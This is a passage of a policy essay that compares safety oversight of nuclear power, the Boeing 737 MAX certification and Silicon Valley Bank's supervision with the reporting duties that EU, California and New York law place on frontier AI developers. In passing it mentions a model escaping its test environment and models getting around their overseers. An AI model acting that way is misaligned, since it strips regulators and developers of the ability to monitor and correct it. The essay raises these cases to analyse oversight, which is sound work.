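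Handling a large volume of reports also costs money. In an older article by InvestigateWest, a news organisation, the director of the NASA system said that its funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts reviewed every report, but only 20% of reports were fully processed. NASA has never established how many accidents the system has prevented, and its newsletter says the number cannot be known.

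A similar system for frontier AI would have more difficulty hiding who had reported. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, control or repair American aircraft, and a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a few companies could be the source of a report that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, and colleagues might well guess who wrote it. The protection in aviation is also for individuals, so it is no guide to how leniently to treat a company that decides, after consulting its lawyers, whether to report.

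### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The FAA must also certify each new type of airliner, and it does not have enough engineers to check everything itself. The law allows it to appoint the manufacturer's own employees to inspect and approve parts of the design on its behalf. In its September 2020 final report on the 737 MAX, the House Transportation Committee wrote that about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers, and in a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

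The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from this sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

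Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who reviewed the certification in 2020 and 2021, found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of this change. The agency's key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they had not known.

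A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities had reached a related conclusion in October 2019. In the documents it submitted, Boeing never presented MCAS as a complete function that someone could evaluate. Different FAA groups received different fragments, and none of them could easily see what the system could do. The FAA therefore already had some of the information it needed, and more documents of the same kind would not have helped.

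Boeing withheld other information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond in four seconds. According to the House committee, several Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. Boeing's chief technical pilot also asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the next year.

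After the first crash, the FAA had much better information. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

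Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also gives the FAA a say in which employees the manufacturer appoints and penalizes undue pressure on them. AI companies have begun to accept outside evaluators on their premises, and it will matter there too who pays the evaluators and whom they must tell about their findings. The ban on false statements in the American AI laws could cover some of what Boeing did, but it would not cover accurate documents that describe a system in pieces, or a design that changes after the regulator has formed its opinion.

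### Silicon Valley Bank

Wills takes bank supervision as his model. Banks send supervisors regular financial statements, and larger banks also send internal risk reports, some of them weekly. A team of examiners monitors each large bank throughout the year and meets its managers. At some of the biggest banks, examiners work permanently in the bank's offices.

The examiners grade a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Liquidity is the ability to pay depositors who want their money back. When examiners find a weakness, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a more urgent version, and the bank must fix the problem. If it doesn't, they can cut its grades, negotiate an agreement or begin formal enforcement.

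Bank examiners' grades and findings are confidential. After one examination, the Federal Reserve (2022) reminded Silicon Valley Bank's managers in a letter not to disclose its contents. Secrecy prevents a poor grade from starting a run, but it also means that depositors and investors cannot react to what the examiners find, so only the supervisors can put pressure on the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, when the state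 closed the bank. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, gives these figures. A later estimate put the loss to the deposit insurance fund at about $16 billion.

The Fed's own review came out in April 2023. Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, wrote in the cover letter that the bank's managers had failed and that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve, 2023). The review's chapter on supervision contains most of the dates in this table.

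| Date | What the supervisors found or did |
| --- | --- |
| May 2021 | Rated the bank's liquidity "Strong" and everything else "Satisfactory" |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity; considered a poor grade for governance and decided they lacked support for it |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Cut management and the overall grade to "Less than satisfactory" and liquidity to "Satisfactory" |
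| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | Told senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion so far that year |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement when the bank failed |

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. In 2021, its supervisors had noticed that its stress tests did not distinguish between types of depositor and that it had not tested its emergency funding plan. In their August 2022 ratings letter, which the Federal Reserve (2023) later published, they warned that failure to fix these problems would probably lead to a worse grade. They still graded the bank's liquidity as satisfactory, seven months before the run on its deposits.

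Part of the delay came from staffing and organization. The Fed supervised banks with less than $100 billion in assets more lightly, and it had no plan for moving a bank into the stricter group. Silicon Valley Bank passed that threshold in February 2021, but the new team did not take over until that summer. Supervisors had spent fewer hours on the bank from 2017 to 2019 even as it grew. Across the Federal Reserve System, supervision staff fell by 3% from 2016 to 2022, while the banking industry's assets rose by 37%.

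The other part was supervisors' reluctance to decide. Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had come under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing one, though no written policy required this. The NRC's inspector general had described the same demand for proof after Davis-Besse. In late 2021, officials hesitated to give the bank a poor grade so soon after an earlier team had given it a good one, though that team might have been harsher. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the Fed's review, describes an older letter to the bank whose findings could have led supervisors to consider a lower grade for management.

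The poor grades of August 2022 created a presumption that the Fed would seek an enforcement agreement, but the officials who had to write it had no deadline. Several offices had to review the draft, and they also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. AI laws that give a developer 72 hours to report an incident have the same gap if they set no deadline for the office that receives the report to respond.

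The Fed's inspector general made a different criticism, that examiners of large banks tended to focus on risk-management processes and looked too little at what rising interest rates were doing to this bank's bonds. An AI office could easily make the same mistake by checking whether a developer's safety framework has all the required parts while paying little attention to the model.

Officials are still arguing about the causes. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's present head of supervision, hired the firm Starling to investigate again. The Fed's notice about the project, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, says that Fed staff wrote the first review quickly and with a limited scope. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports Starling's first findings that supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses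 by March 2022, that some believed it was safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) adds that a second interim review blamed the division of power between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks.

Barr's reviewers thought looser rules after 2018, and the change in attitude that came with them, had contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure, but Bowman says the new review clears the 2018 changes. Several senators had objected to Starling, the firm conducting the new review, before it reported. In a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), they wrote that the firm appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Fed while it loosened the rules. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights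 for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the new review's first instalment as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

In an October speech, Bowman said that none of the 54 findings issued since 2019 addressed the bank's core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This conflicts with the Fed's 2023 list, which includes six findings on liquidity and one on interest-rate modelling. She may mean that those findings dealt with the bank's methods and never told it to reduce the risks themselves, which would be consistent with the inspector general's criticism. The old and new reviews agree on the main point, that the supervisors had the information in time and did not use it well enough.

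### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Wills argues that supervision is an established approach where companies know more than the government, and he lists aviation safety and nuclear power among his examples. Frontier AI companies also know more than the government, but the methods that worked in those industries depended on conditions that AI regulators mostly lack.

A reactor operator knows an event is reportable when the plant has broken a limit in its licence or a safety system has failed to do a defined job. Engineers can use records of how often valves and pumps fail to estimate how close a near miss came to damaging the reactor core. For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent to the licence limits is a safety framework that the developer wrote itself, and nobody has reliable failure rates for the model's safeguards. One developer might call a behaviour an incident while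 another calls the same behaviour an ordinary bug.

Resident inspectors are useful at a reactor partly because much of the evidence is physical, and they can hear a pump or see a puddle. At an AI company, as at a bank, the evidence is mostly logs, test results and messages, and officials with access could examine much of it from elsewhere. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had that kind of access but did not act in time.

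By the end of 2022 the Fed had 15 full-time staff on Silicon Valley Bank alone. There are so few frontier AI developers that a government could pay for a team of that size at each leading company. But having so few also makes it harder to judge what is normal. The Fed runs some examinations at many banks at once, which lets it see which bank is unusual, while an AI official has only four or five developers to compare, all of them changing their methods. The official also has few places to work after leaving the job other than the companies she supervises.

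Perhaps the most worrying difference is how fast AI development moves. Silicon Valley Bank doubled in size twice in a few years, and the Fed issued the bank's grades for 2021 in August 2022. A frontier developer can train a model, use it internally and replace it in the time the Fed took to issue those grades. The FAA's trouble with MCAS began with a change to one system during a certification that lasted about five years.

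These cases are also a biased sample, because investigators wrote about Davis-Besse, the 737 MAX and Silicon Valley Bank after something had gone wrong. If supervisors quietly persuade a bank to sell its riskiest bonds and it survives, nobody commissions a review, and confidentiality rules keep the episode from the public. If supervisors prevented nine out of ten failures, the published record would contain only the tenth, and a reader might conclude that supervision never works. Readers could also give the Aviation Safety Reporting System too much credit, because flying has become much safer during its 50 years. Engines, radar and training improved over the same period, and no comparable country went without all of these improvements, so researchers lack a comparison that would isolate the effect of the reports.

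Investigators also work with hindsight. Once a bank has failed, they can easily pick out the important warning from dozens of findings, many of them about computer passwords and suppliers. The supervisors had to choose among those findings without knowing what would happen.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. The seven months that the Fed spent drafting an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank show that a regulator does not always act once it has the facts. Inspectors on the premises do not always discover what a company hides, as the hole in the reactor lid shows. To find out how often such failures happen, researchers would need the confidential files on the banks and reactors where nothing went wrong.

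## What the laws require developers to report about training, release and internal use

In the nuclear power, aviation and banking cases, much depended on what the regulator had received and when. The texts of the AI laws show what a developer must tell officials when it trains a model, when it releases one and while its own staff use it, but not how much detail companies put into their confidential reports or whether anyone reads them.

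### Training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which is no longer in force, required companies to tell the US government about training any model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models that learned mainly from genetic sequences. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that companies also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm.

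The order did not specify what a report had to contain. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department adopted a final rule. California and New York later used the same threshold in their own laws but left out the duty to report on training.

The European Union does require notice of a training run. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

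Suppose a company plans to train a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^25 operations in total. That is six times the EU threshold but only 60% of the American one.

The company can also calculate the figure from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, together do 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day.

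Suppose that after the first run the company uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. This takes another 5 × 10^25 operations on the same chips.

| Stage | Total operations | Days of computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model crosses the EU threshold | 1 × 10^25 | 2.9 |
| First run ends | 6 × 10^25 | 17.4 |
| Model crosses the California and New York threshold | 1 × 10^26 | 28.9 |
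| Reinforcement learning ends | 1.1 × 10^26 | 31.8 |

The model crosses the EU threshold on day 3, but the two weeks can start earlier, when it "becomes known" that the model will cross it. Otherwise, the company could wait until day 17 to send its notice, a day before the first run ends. The Commission reasons in its guidelines that developers reserve computing power well before a large run, so they should estimate the total before they start. A company that estimates a month ahead that it will cross the threshold must therefore notify officials at least two weeks before the run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep track of its computing during training and afterwards, in case the total rises.

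The model crosses the American threshold only because the state laws count later training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original run.

The same model may have different computation totals under EU and California rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that generates private training data with another model must count that computation, including the computation for data it discards. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. SB 53 doesn't list what to include or leave out, and it doesn't explain how to estimate the total. The Commission also allows an error of up to 30%, based on the company's best judgement, so a company that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations could actually be using 1.17 × 10^25 without having sent a notice.

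In the notice, the company only has to give the amount of computation, to two significant figures, and explain how it estimated this. It doesn't have to describe the model's expected abilities or safeguards unless it argues that the model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk. In that case, the Commission strongly advises it to supply forecasts of test results and details of the model's design and data. The Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason for an exemption, and the company's duties continue while officials decide.

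The notice is still useful because an official who receives it learns that a large model is coming, and roughly how large, and can start asking questions before it exists. In California, an official might first hear of the model from the company's announcement.

### Safety frameworks

The EU notice also sets a deadline for developers that have signed the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts wrote this voluntary code to describe in detail how developers can meet the AI Act's much shorter requirements. A signatory must approve its safety framework no later than four weeks after the notice and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

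The framework must define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards the company would need at each one. It must also set out how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk with tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This forecast, which the American laws don't require, could help an agency decide which specialists to hire.

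SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework describing how they approach ten topics, including defining dangerous capabilities, protecting the weights of unreleased models, responding to incidents and managing the risks of internal use. New York requires an identical framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

In both states, the developer must publish any material change to its framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It can therefore weaken a safeguard up to a month before explaining why. But anyone can compare the old and new versions, whereas the EU's unredacted copies go only to officials.

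Signatories of the Code must reassess their frameworks at least once a year after release, or sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. Each assessment must list every case in which the company did not follow its own framework and explain why. Signatories must send each updated framework to the AI Office, but they need only keep records of the decisions behind it in case the office asks for them. California can penalize a developer for violating its own framework but does not require it to keep a list of violations.

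### Reports at release

When a signatory releases a model in the EU, it must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report has to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. A company might write that its reasoning depends on the model being unable to plan a cyberattack without help. If the model later gains that ability, the company has to revise the report.

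The company must include all test results relevant to understanding these risks. It explains how it ran and scored each test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and how the model compares with people where a comparison exists. It attaches reports from outside evaluators or explains why it used none. The report also covers the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any discovery that changes the risks more generally, such as a training method that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

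For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. This makes it harder for the company to show officials only its most favourable material, as Milgrom's model predicts it will when the reader has limited time. Five examples will usually reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If the model misbehaves in half of all attempts, five random examples will include at least one bad one 97% of the time, but if it misbehaves in 5% of attempts, they will do so only 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 100 examples would reveal the rarer fault more than 99% of the time. The company draws the sample itself, so officials have to trust that it is random.

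The report is due by the day of release, but a company can deliver it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must send an interim version with its justification and any wider changes in risk. Officials may therefore not receive the test results until three weeks after release.

The American reports, which SB 53 calls transparency reports, are shorter and public. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and other steps they took under their frameworks. Morrison Foerster describes New York's transparency reports as identical.

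| | EU Model Report under the Code | California and New York transparency report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reads it | AI Office; the public gets a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce risk | Anyone |
| When it is due | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | By release |
| Test results | All that matter for the risks, with methods and random examples | Summaries |
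| Permitted redactions | Only those that national security laws require | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal requirements |
| Updates | When the justification weakens, and usually every six months for the most capable models | When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model |

EU officials receive far more information than their American counterparts, who read the same redacted document as everyone else. Rival companies, journalists and academics can check the American document for mistakes and omissions, but they see only a summary of the European one. If the AI Office lacked the staff to review a Model Report properly, few other people could do it.

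The laws also differ in how they treat further training. Suppose the company in the example releases its model after the first run, at 6 × 10^25 operations, and does the reinforcement learning later. The original release requires a Model Report in the EU but nothing in California, because the model is below the state's threshold. When the company releases the retrained version, it updates its EU report and publishes its first transparency report in California.

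Under the Commission's guidelines, the retrained version is still the same model because the same company retrained it. An outside company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power (here, 2 × 10^25 operations), according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and makes each large developer describe in its framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

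Signatories also prepare technical documentation that the AI Office sees only on request. They use the Code's form to record the number of parameters, the size and sources of the training data, the energy used in training and the computing time on each type of chip. They keep this record for ten years after release. When the AI Office asks for an item, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can request only what is strictly necessary for its task.

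A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act. It must report its safety measures to the AI Office and show how they satisfy the law. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with the Code's. The developer may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how it works.

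The Code of Practice states that signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Most of the relevant companies have signed, and the AI Office prefers to settle questions with them in technical discussions before it uses its formal powers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office gained those powers on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Officials may therefore know less about an older model that millions of people still use than about a new one.

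### Internal use

Large developers must send California and New York confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this wording does not directly require them to assess that risk. The pressure to do so comes from their frameworks, which must describe how the developer assesses and manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

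The state should hear about each new model if a developer's framework requires an assessment before staff begin using it widely, but it will hear much less if the framework requires only one review a year. Kolt and colleagues warned that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The wording of the state laws creates this incentive, since a developer that does fewer assessments has less to report.

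SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain. A developer may not have to name the model, describe its abilities or explain what staff allow it to do without supervision. It might comply just by stating that it had assessed the risk and found it low. Officials would learn little from such a reassuring statement, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

A developer that replaces California's three-monthly schedule with another "reasonable" one can delay its summaries by months. Suppose a developer chooses to report every January. Its staff start using a new model in February, and it releases the model in September. California would receive the summary of the risks from the model's internal use four months after the public could use the model. The attorney general could argue in court that a yearly schedule is unreasonable, but SB 53 does not define "reasonable".

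Developers submit these summaries through a secure online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them. SB 53 allows the office to share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but does not list internal-use summaries among the documents the office may share. The office's annual public report will not cover them either, so a worrying summary could stay with the few staff at the disaster agency who are allowed to read it.

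EU duties depend mainly on release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. One of the Act's explanatory recitals also exempts models used for purely internal processes if these processes are not essential for a product or service supplied to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that trained a very capable model and never released it would probably not have to send the AI Office a Model Report. The exemption applies less clearly if the model writes most of the code for the company's commercial products.

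If the company does intend to release the model, the EU's rules cover internal use from the start of the main training run, which the Commission treats as the start of the model's life. The company must assess and reduce the model's risks from then on. Signatories of the Code may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Their Model Reports must describe how they have used the model so far, including to build, monitor or test other models.

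But the Model Report arrives only at release. Suppose the company in the example finishes training in May, uses the model internally all summer and releases it in September. The AI Office gets a notice before training and a framework soon after, then may receive no further scheduled report on the model until September. California could receive a summary of the risks from internal use during the summer, but would have had no notice of the training.

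EU rules also cover some versions that stay inside the company. If a developer releases a model and keeps a more advanced version for its own staff, both count as the same model as long as they come from the same original training run. The Code specifically includes versions with few or no safeguards. A new training run produces a new model, and the developer has fewer duties in Europe if it keeps that model internal. The summaries that California and New York require cover such a model even if the developer never releases it.

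### How a 2024 proposal compares with the laws

Kolt and colleagues published the most detailed early plan for such reports. Several contributors worked at Google DeepMind, which would have had to file the reports. The plan divides the information by sensitivity. Only governments would receive details of how companies build and use their models. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers.

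| What developers would report | Who would receive it | EU | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical details of current models | Government | Yes, partly on request | No |
| Current and planned training runs | Government | Partly: notice of computing power, and some plans under the Code | No |
| Current and expected uses | Government | Yes, under the Code | Intended uses only |
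| Risk assessments | Government, experts, other developers | Yes, in detail under the Code | Summaries |
| Harmful incidents and near misses | Government, experts, other developers | Serious incidents; limited data on near misses | Incidents that meet a narrow definition |
| Evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, experts, other developers | Yes, under the Code | Only as part of risk summaries |
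| Safeguards in the model | Government, experts, other developers | Yes, under the Code | In frameworks and summaries |
| The company's own risk management | Government, experts, other developers | Yes, under the Code | In frameworks |

The EU has adopted most of the list in some form, but much of it is in a voluntary code. The states have made a smaller part compulsory. Neither the EU nor any of the states requires anything as specific as the plan's appendices, which suggest that developers report the location of the data centres used for training and list all the biology-related data the model learned from.

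Kolt and colleagues also wanted developers to learn from each other. A company would receive its competitors' safety information only if it contributed its own. Officials would know which company sent each report, but other developers would see some of the more damaging reports without the company's name. Even within government, a report on biological weapons might go only to the agency that deals with them.

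The AI Act and the state laws require officials to protect what developers send them, but give developers no reporting channel for seeing competitors' confidential findings. Developers can read each other's public reports, and California will publish combined figures on incidents without names, but these may be too general for an engineer who needs to know how another company's safeguard failed. Airlines had much the same problem before the crash of TWA Flight 514.

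Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting companies from some legal liability for what they report. SB 53 does not offer this protection; it excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but true statements can still be used against the developer. In the EU, signatories of the Code recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is much weaker than immunity. The proposal lawmakers adopted most fully was to penalize companies that misreport.

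### Whether computing power is the right trigger

Most of these duties depend on the number of computing operations used in training, which developers can estimate beforehand. The European Commission also favors this measure because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, but concedes that computing power is an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models. As chips get cheaper, it will also cover more and more companies that are no longer at the frontier.

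A developer can also make a small model more capable by training it on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. Suppose another company trains a model with 5 × 10^10 parameters on 5 × 10^12 tokens generated by the model in the earlier example. The training takes 1.5 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text takes about two operations per token for each of the larger model's parameters, or 5 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company counts both, for a total of 6.5 × 10^24, but not the computation used to train the larger model. The small model therefore stays below the EU threshold even if it has learned many of the larger one's dangerous abilities.

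The alternative is to regulate companies instead of models, and to decide which companies are covered by their revenue or their spending on AI research. Many of the risks that officials want to know about depend on how the whole company operates, including how well it protects its model weights and whether it lets models work unsupervised. Revenue is also easier to check than computing power, because accountants and tax authorities already examine it. A company's coverage would not change with each new model, and it could not avoid the rules by training just below a computing threshold.

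New York's legislature partly accepted this reasoning, or at least its result. According to Morrison Foerster, the legislature replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. It kept computing power in the definition of a frontier model, so most of the duties apply only to companies that meet both thresholds.

A revenue threshold can also miss a laboratory that raises billions of dollars from investors and sells almost nothing. If such a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $100 million a year, SB 53 would require it to publish the seven basic facts and report incidents. The law would not require a framework, risk assessments or summaries of internal use, even though a company that keeps its best model for itself may well have little to sell. Because the law counts the previous year's revenue, a developer whose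 revenue grew from $50 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need another law. A threshold based on research spending would cover a rich laboratory without customers, but officials would have to define AI research and obtain figures that private companies do not normally publish. Any rule for companies also needs some technical test, or it would cover unrelated large businesses such as supermarket chains.

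The EU deals with these difficulties by letting officials make exceptions. In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission lists grounds on which it can designate a model that falls below the threshold, including the model's measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. California can change its definitions only through the legislature, which will receive the Department of Technology's first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

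Computing power is a sensible trigger for notice of a training run because the developer knows the figure in advance. It is a poorer guide to which companies should explain their internal use, because the model's abilities and how much freedom it has matter more there. The EU's power to designate models only partly solves this problem, because officials would first have to discover what the distilled model in the example could do, and its developer would not have had to notify them.

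## How the oversight bodies are set up and how independent they are

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Even a complete report from a developer can achieve nothing if the office that receives it has a similar conflict of interest, or if someone with other priorities can overrule that office. Five questions help establish how free an oversight body is to act on what it learns.

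- Who appoints its head, and who can remove them?
- Who pays for it?
- Does it also promote the AI industry?
- Can it make rules and impose penalties itself?
- Must it publish what it learns?

The first three concern pressure. A governor might dismiss an official who annoys a large employer, a legislature might cut her budget, and an agency that is trying to attract AI companies might go easy on them. The fourth matters because an office that can't act on its own depends on someone else's willingness to act. Publication gives outsiders a chance to notice if the office does too little.

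The table covers the four bodies that have a statute. The American AI laws do not cover how the head of the body is appointed or removed, so those entries come from general state law.

| | EU AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services | New York DIGIT office | Illinois Emergency Management Agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the head | European Commission | Governor, with the state senate's consent | The office answers to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints with the senate's consent | Governor, with the state senate's consent |
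| Who pays | EU budget | State budget | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Promotes AI industry? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Makes rules? | The Commission can, within limits | Only to accept federal rules in place of its own incident reporting | Yes, broadly | No general power |
| Who imposes penalties | The Commission | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues; the office for registration failures | A court, if the attorney general sues; the agency for registration failures |
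| Highest main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly report on incidents | None required | From January 2027, to the legislature and governor | From January 2028, to the governor and legislative leaders | From January 2029, to the legislature and governor |

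### The AI Office and its Scientific Panel

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no separate legal identity. The Commission appoints the Office's head in the same way as its other senior officials. Developers pay nothing towards the Office's costs, although the largest online platforms pay a fee for their supervision under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

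The AI Office is weakest on separating oversight from promotion. The European Commission wants Europe to build and use more AI, and the Office helps run programmes for that purpose. The conflict is less direct than the Atomic Energy Commission's was, because most of the developers with the heaviest duties are American. But the French company Mistral has also signed the Code of Practice, and officials who hope it will catch up with its rivals may be reluctant to burden it.

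The EU AI Office has the strongest enforcement powers of the four bodies. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission fines developers directly, whereas 27 national authorities enforce the EU's privacy law, some of them understaffed. Fines are capped at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the cap would be more than €9 billion.

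The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which none of the American state offices can do. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The Commission as a whole makes these formal decisions, so a sensitive case could reach commissioners who are also negotiating trade with the developer's home government.

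The AI Act partly compensates for this with a Scientific Panel of independent experts. Panel members may not have ties to any AI provider or take instructions from anyone, and they must publicly declare their interests. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Office can evaluate a model itself only after such an alert or if the developer's documents are insufficient to answer its questions. It can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

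The panel can raise a concern that officials would rather avoid, without waiting for the developer to report anything. But the Commission selects the panel's members and can choose whether to use its powers after an alert. The panel itself cannot fine a company or order a test.

The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets. The AI Act doesn't require a yearly account of incidents with these models. As passed in 2024, it requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has enough powers and resources, and to send the results to the European Parliament and the member states.

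### California splits the work in two

In California, the Office of Emergency Services reads the reports but cannot punish anyone. The governor appoints its director and can dismiss her at any time. Only the attorney general, who does not automatically receive the reports, can sue for penalties. Voters elect the attorney general, so the governor cannot stop a lawsuit by firing the person who brings it.

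California's SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to other state agencies but does not require it to. The law gives employees the right to report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, but it doesn't mention employees reporting to the emergency office. If an engineer told the attorney general that her employer had hidden an incident, someone would have to check her complaint against the emergency office's reports, and the law doesn't assign anyone to do this.

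The office can make rules only about whether a federal reporting requirement is strict enough to replace the state's. It cannot define a "reasonable" schedule for internal-use summaries or demand more detail in them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. To answer the bill's opponents, legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

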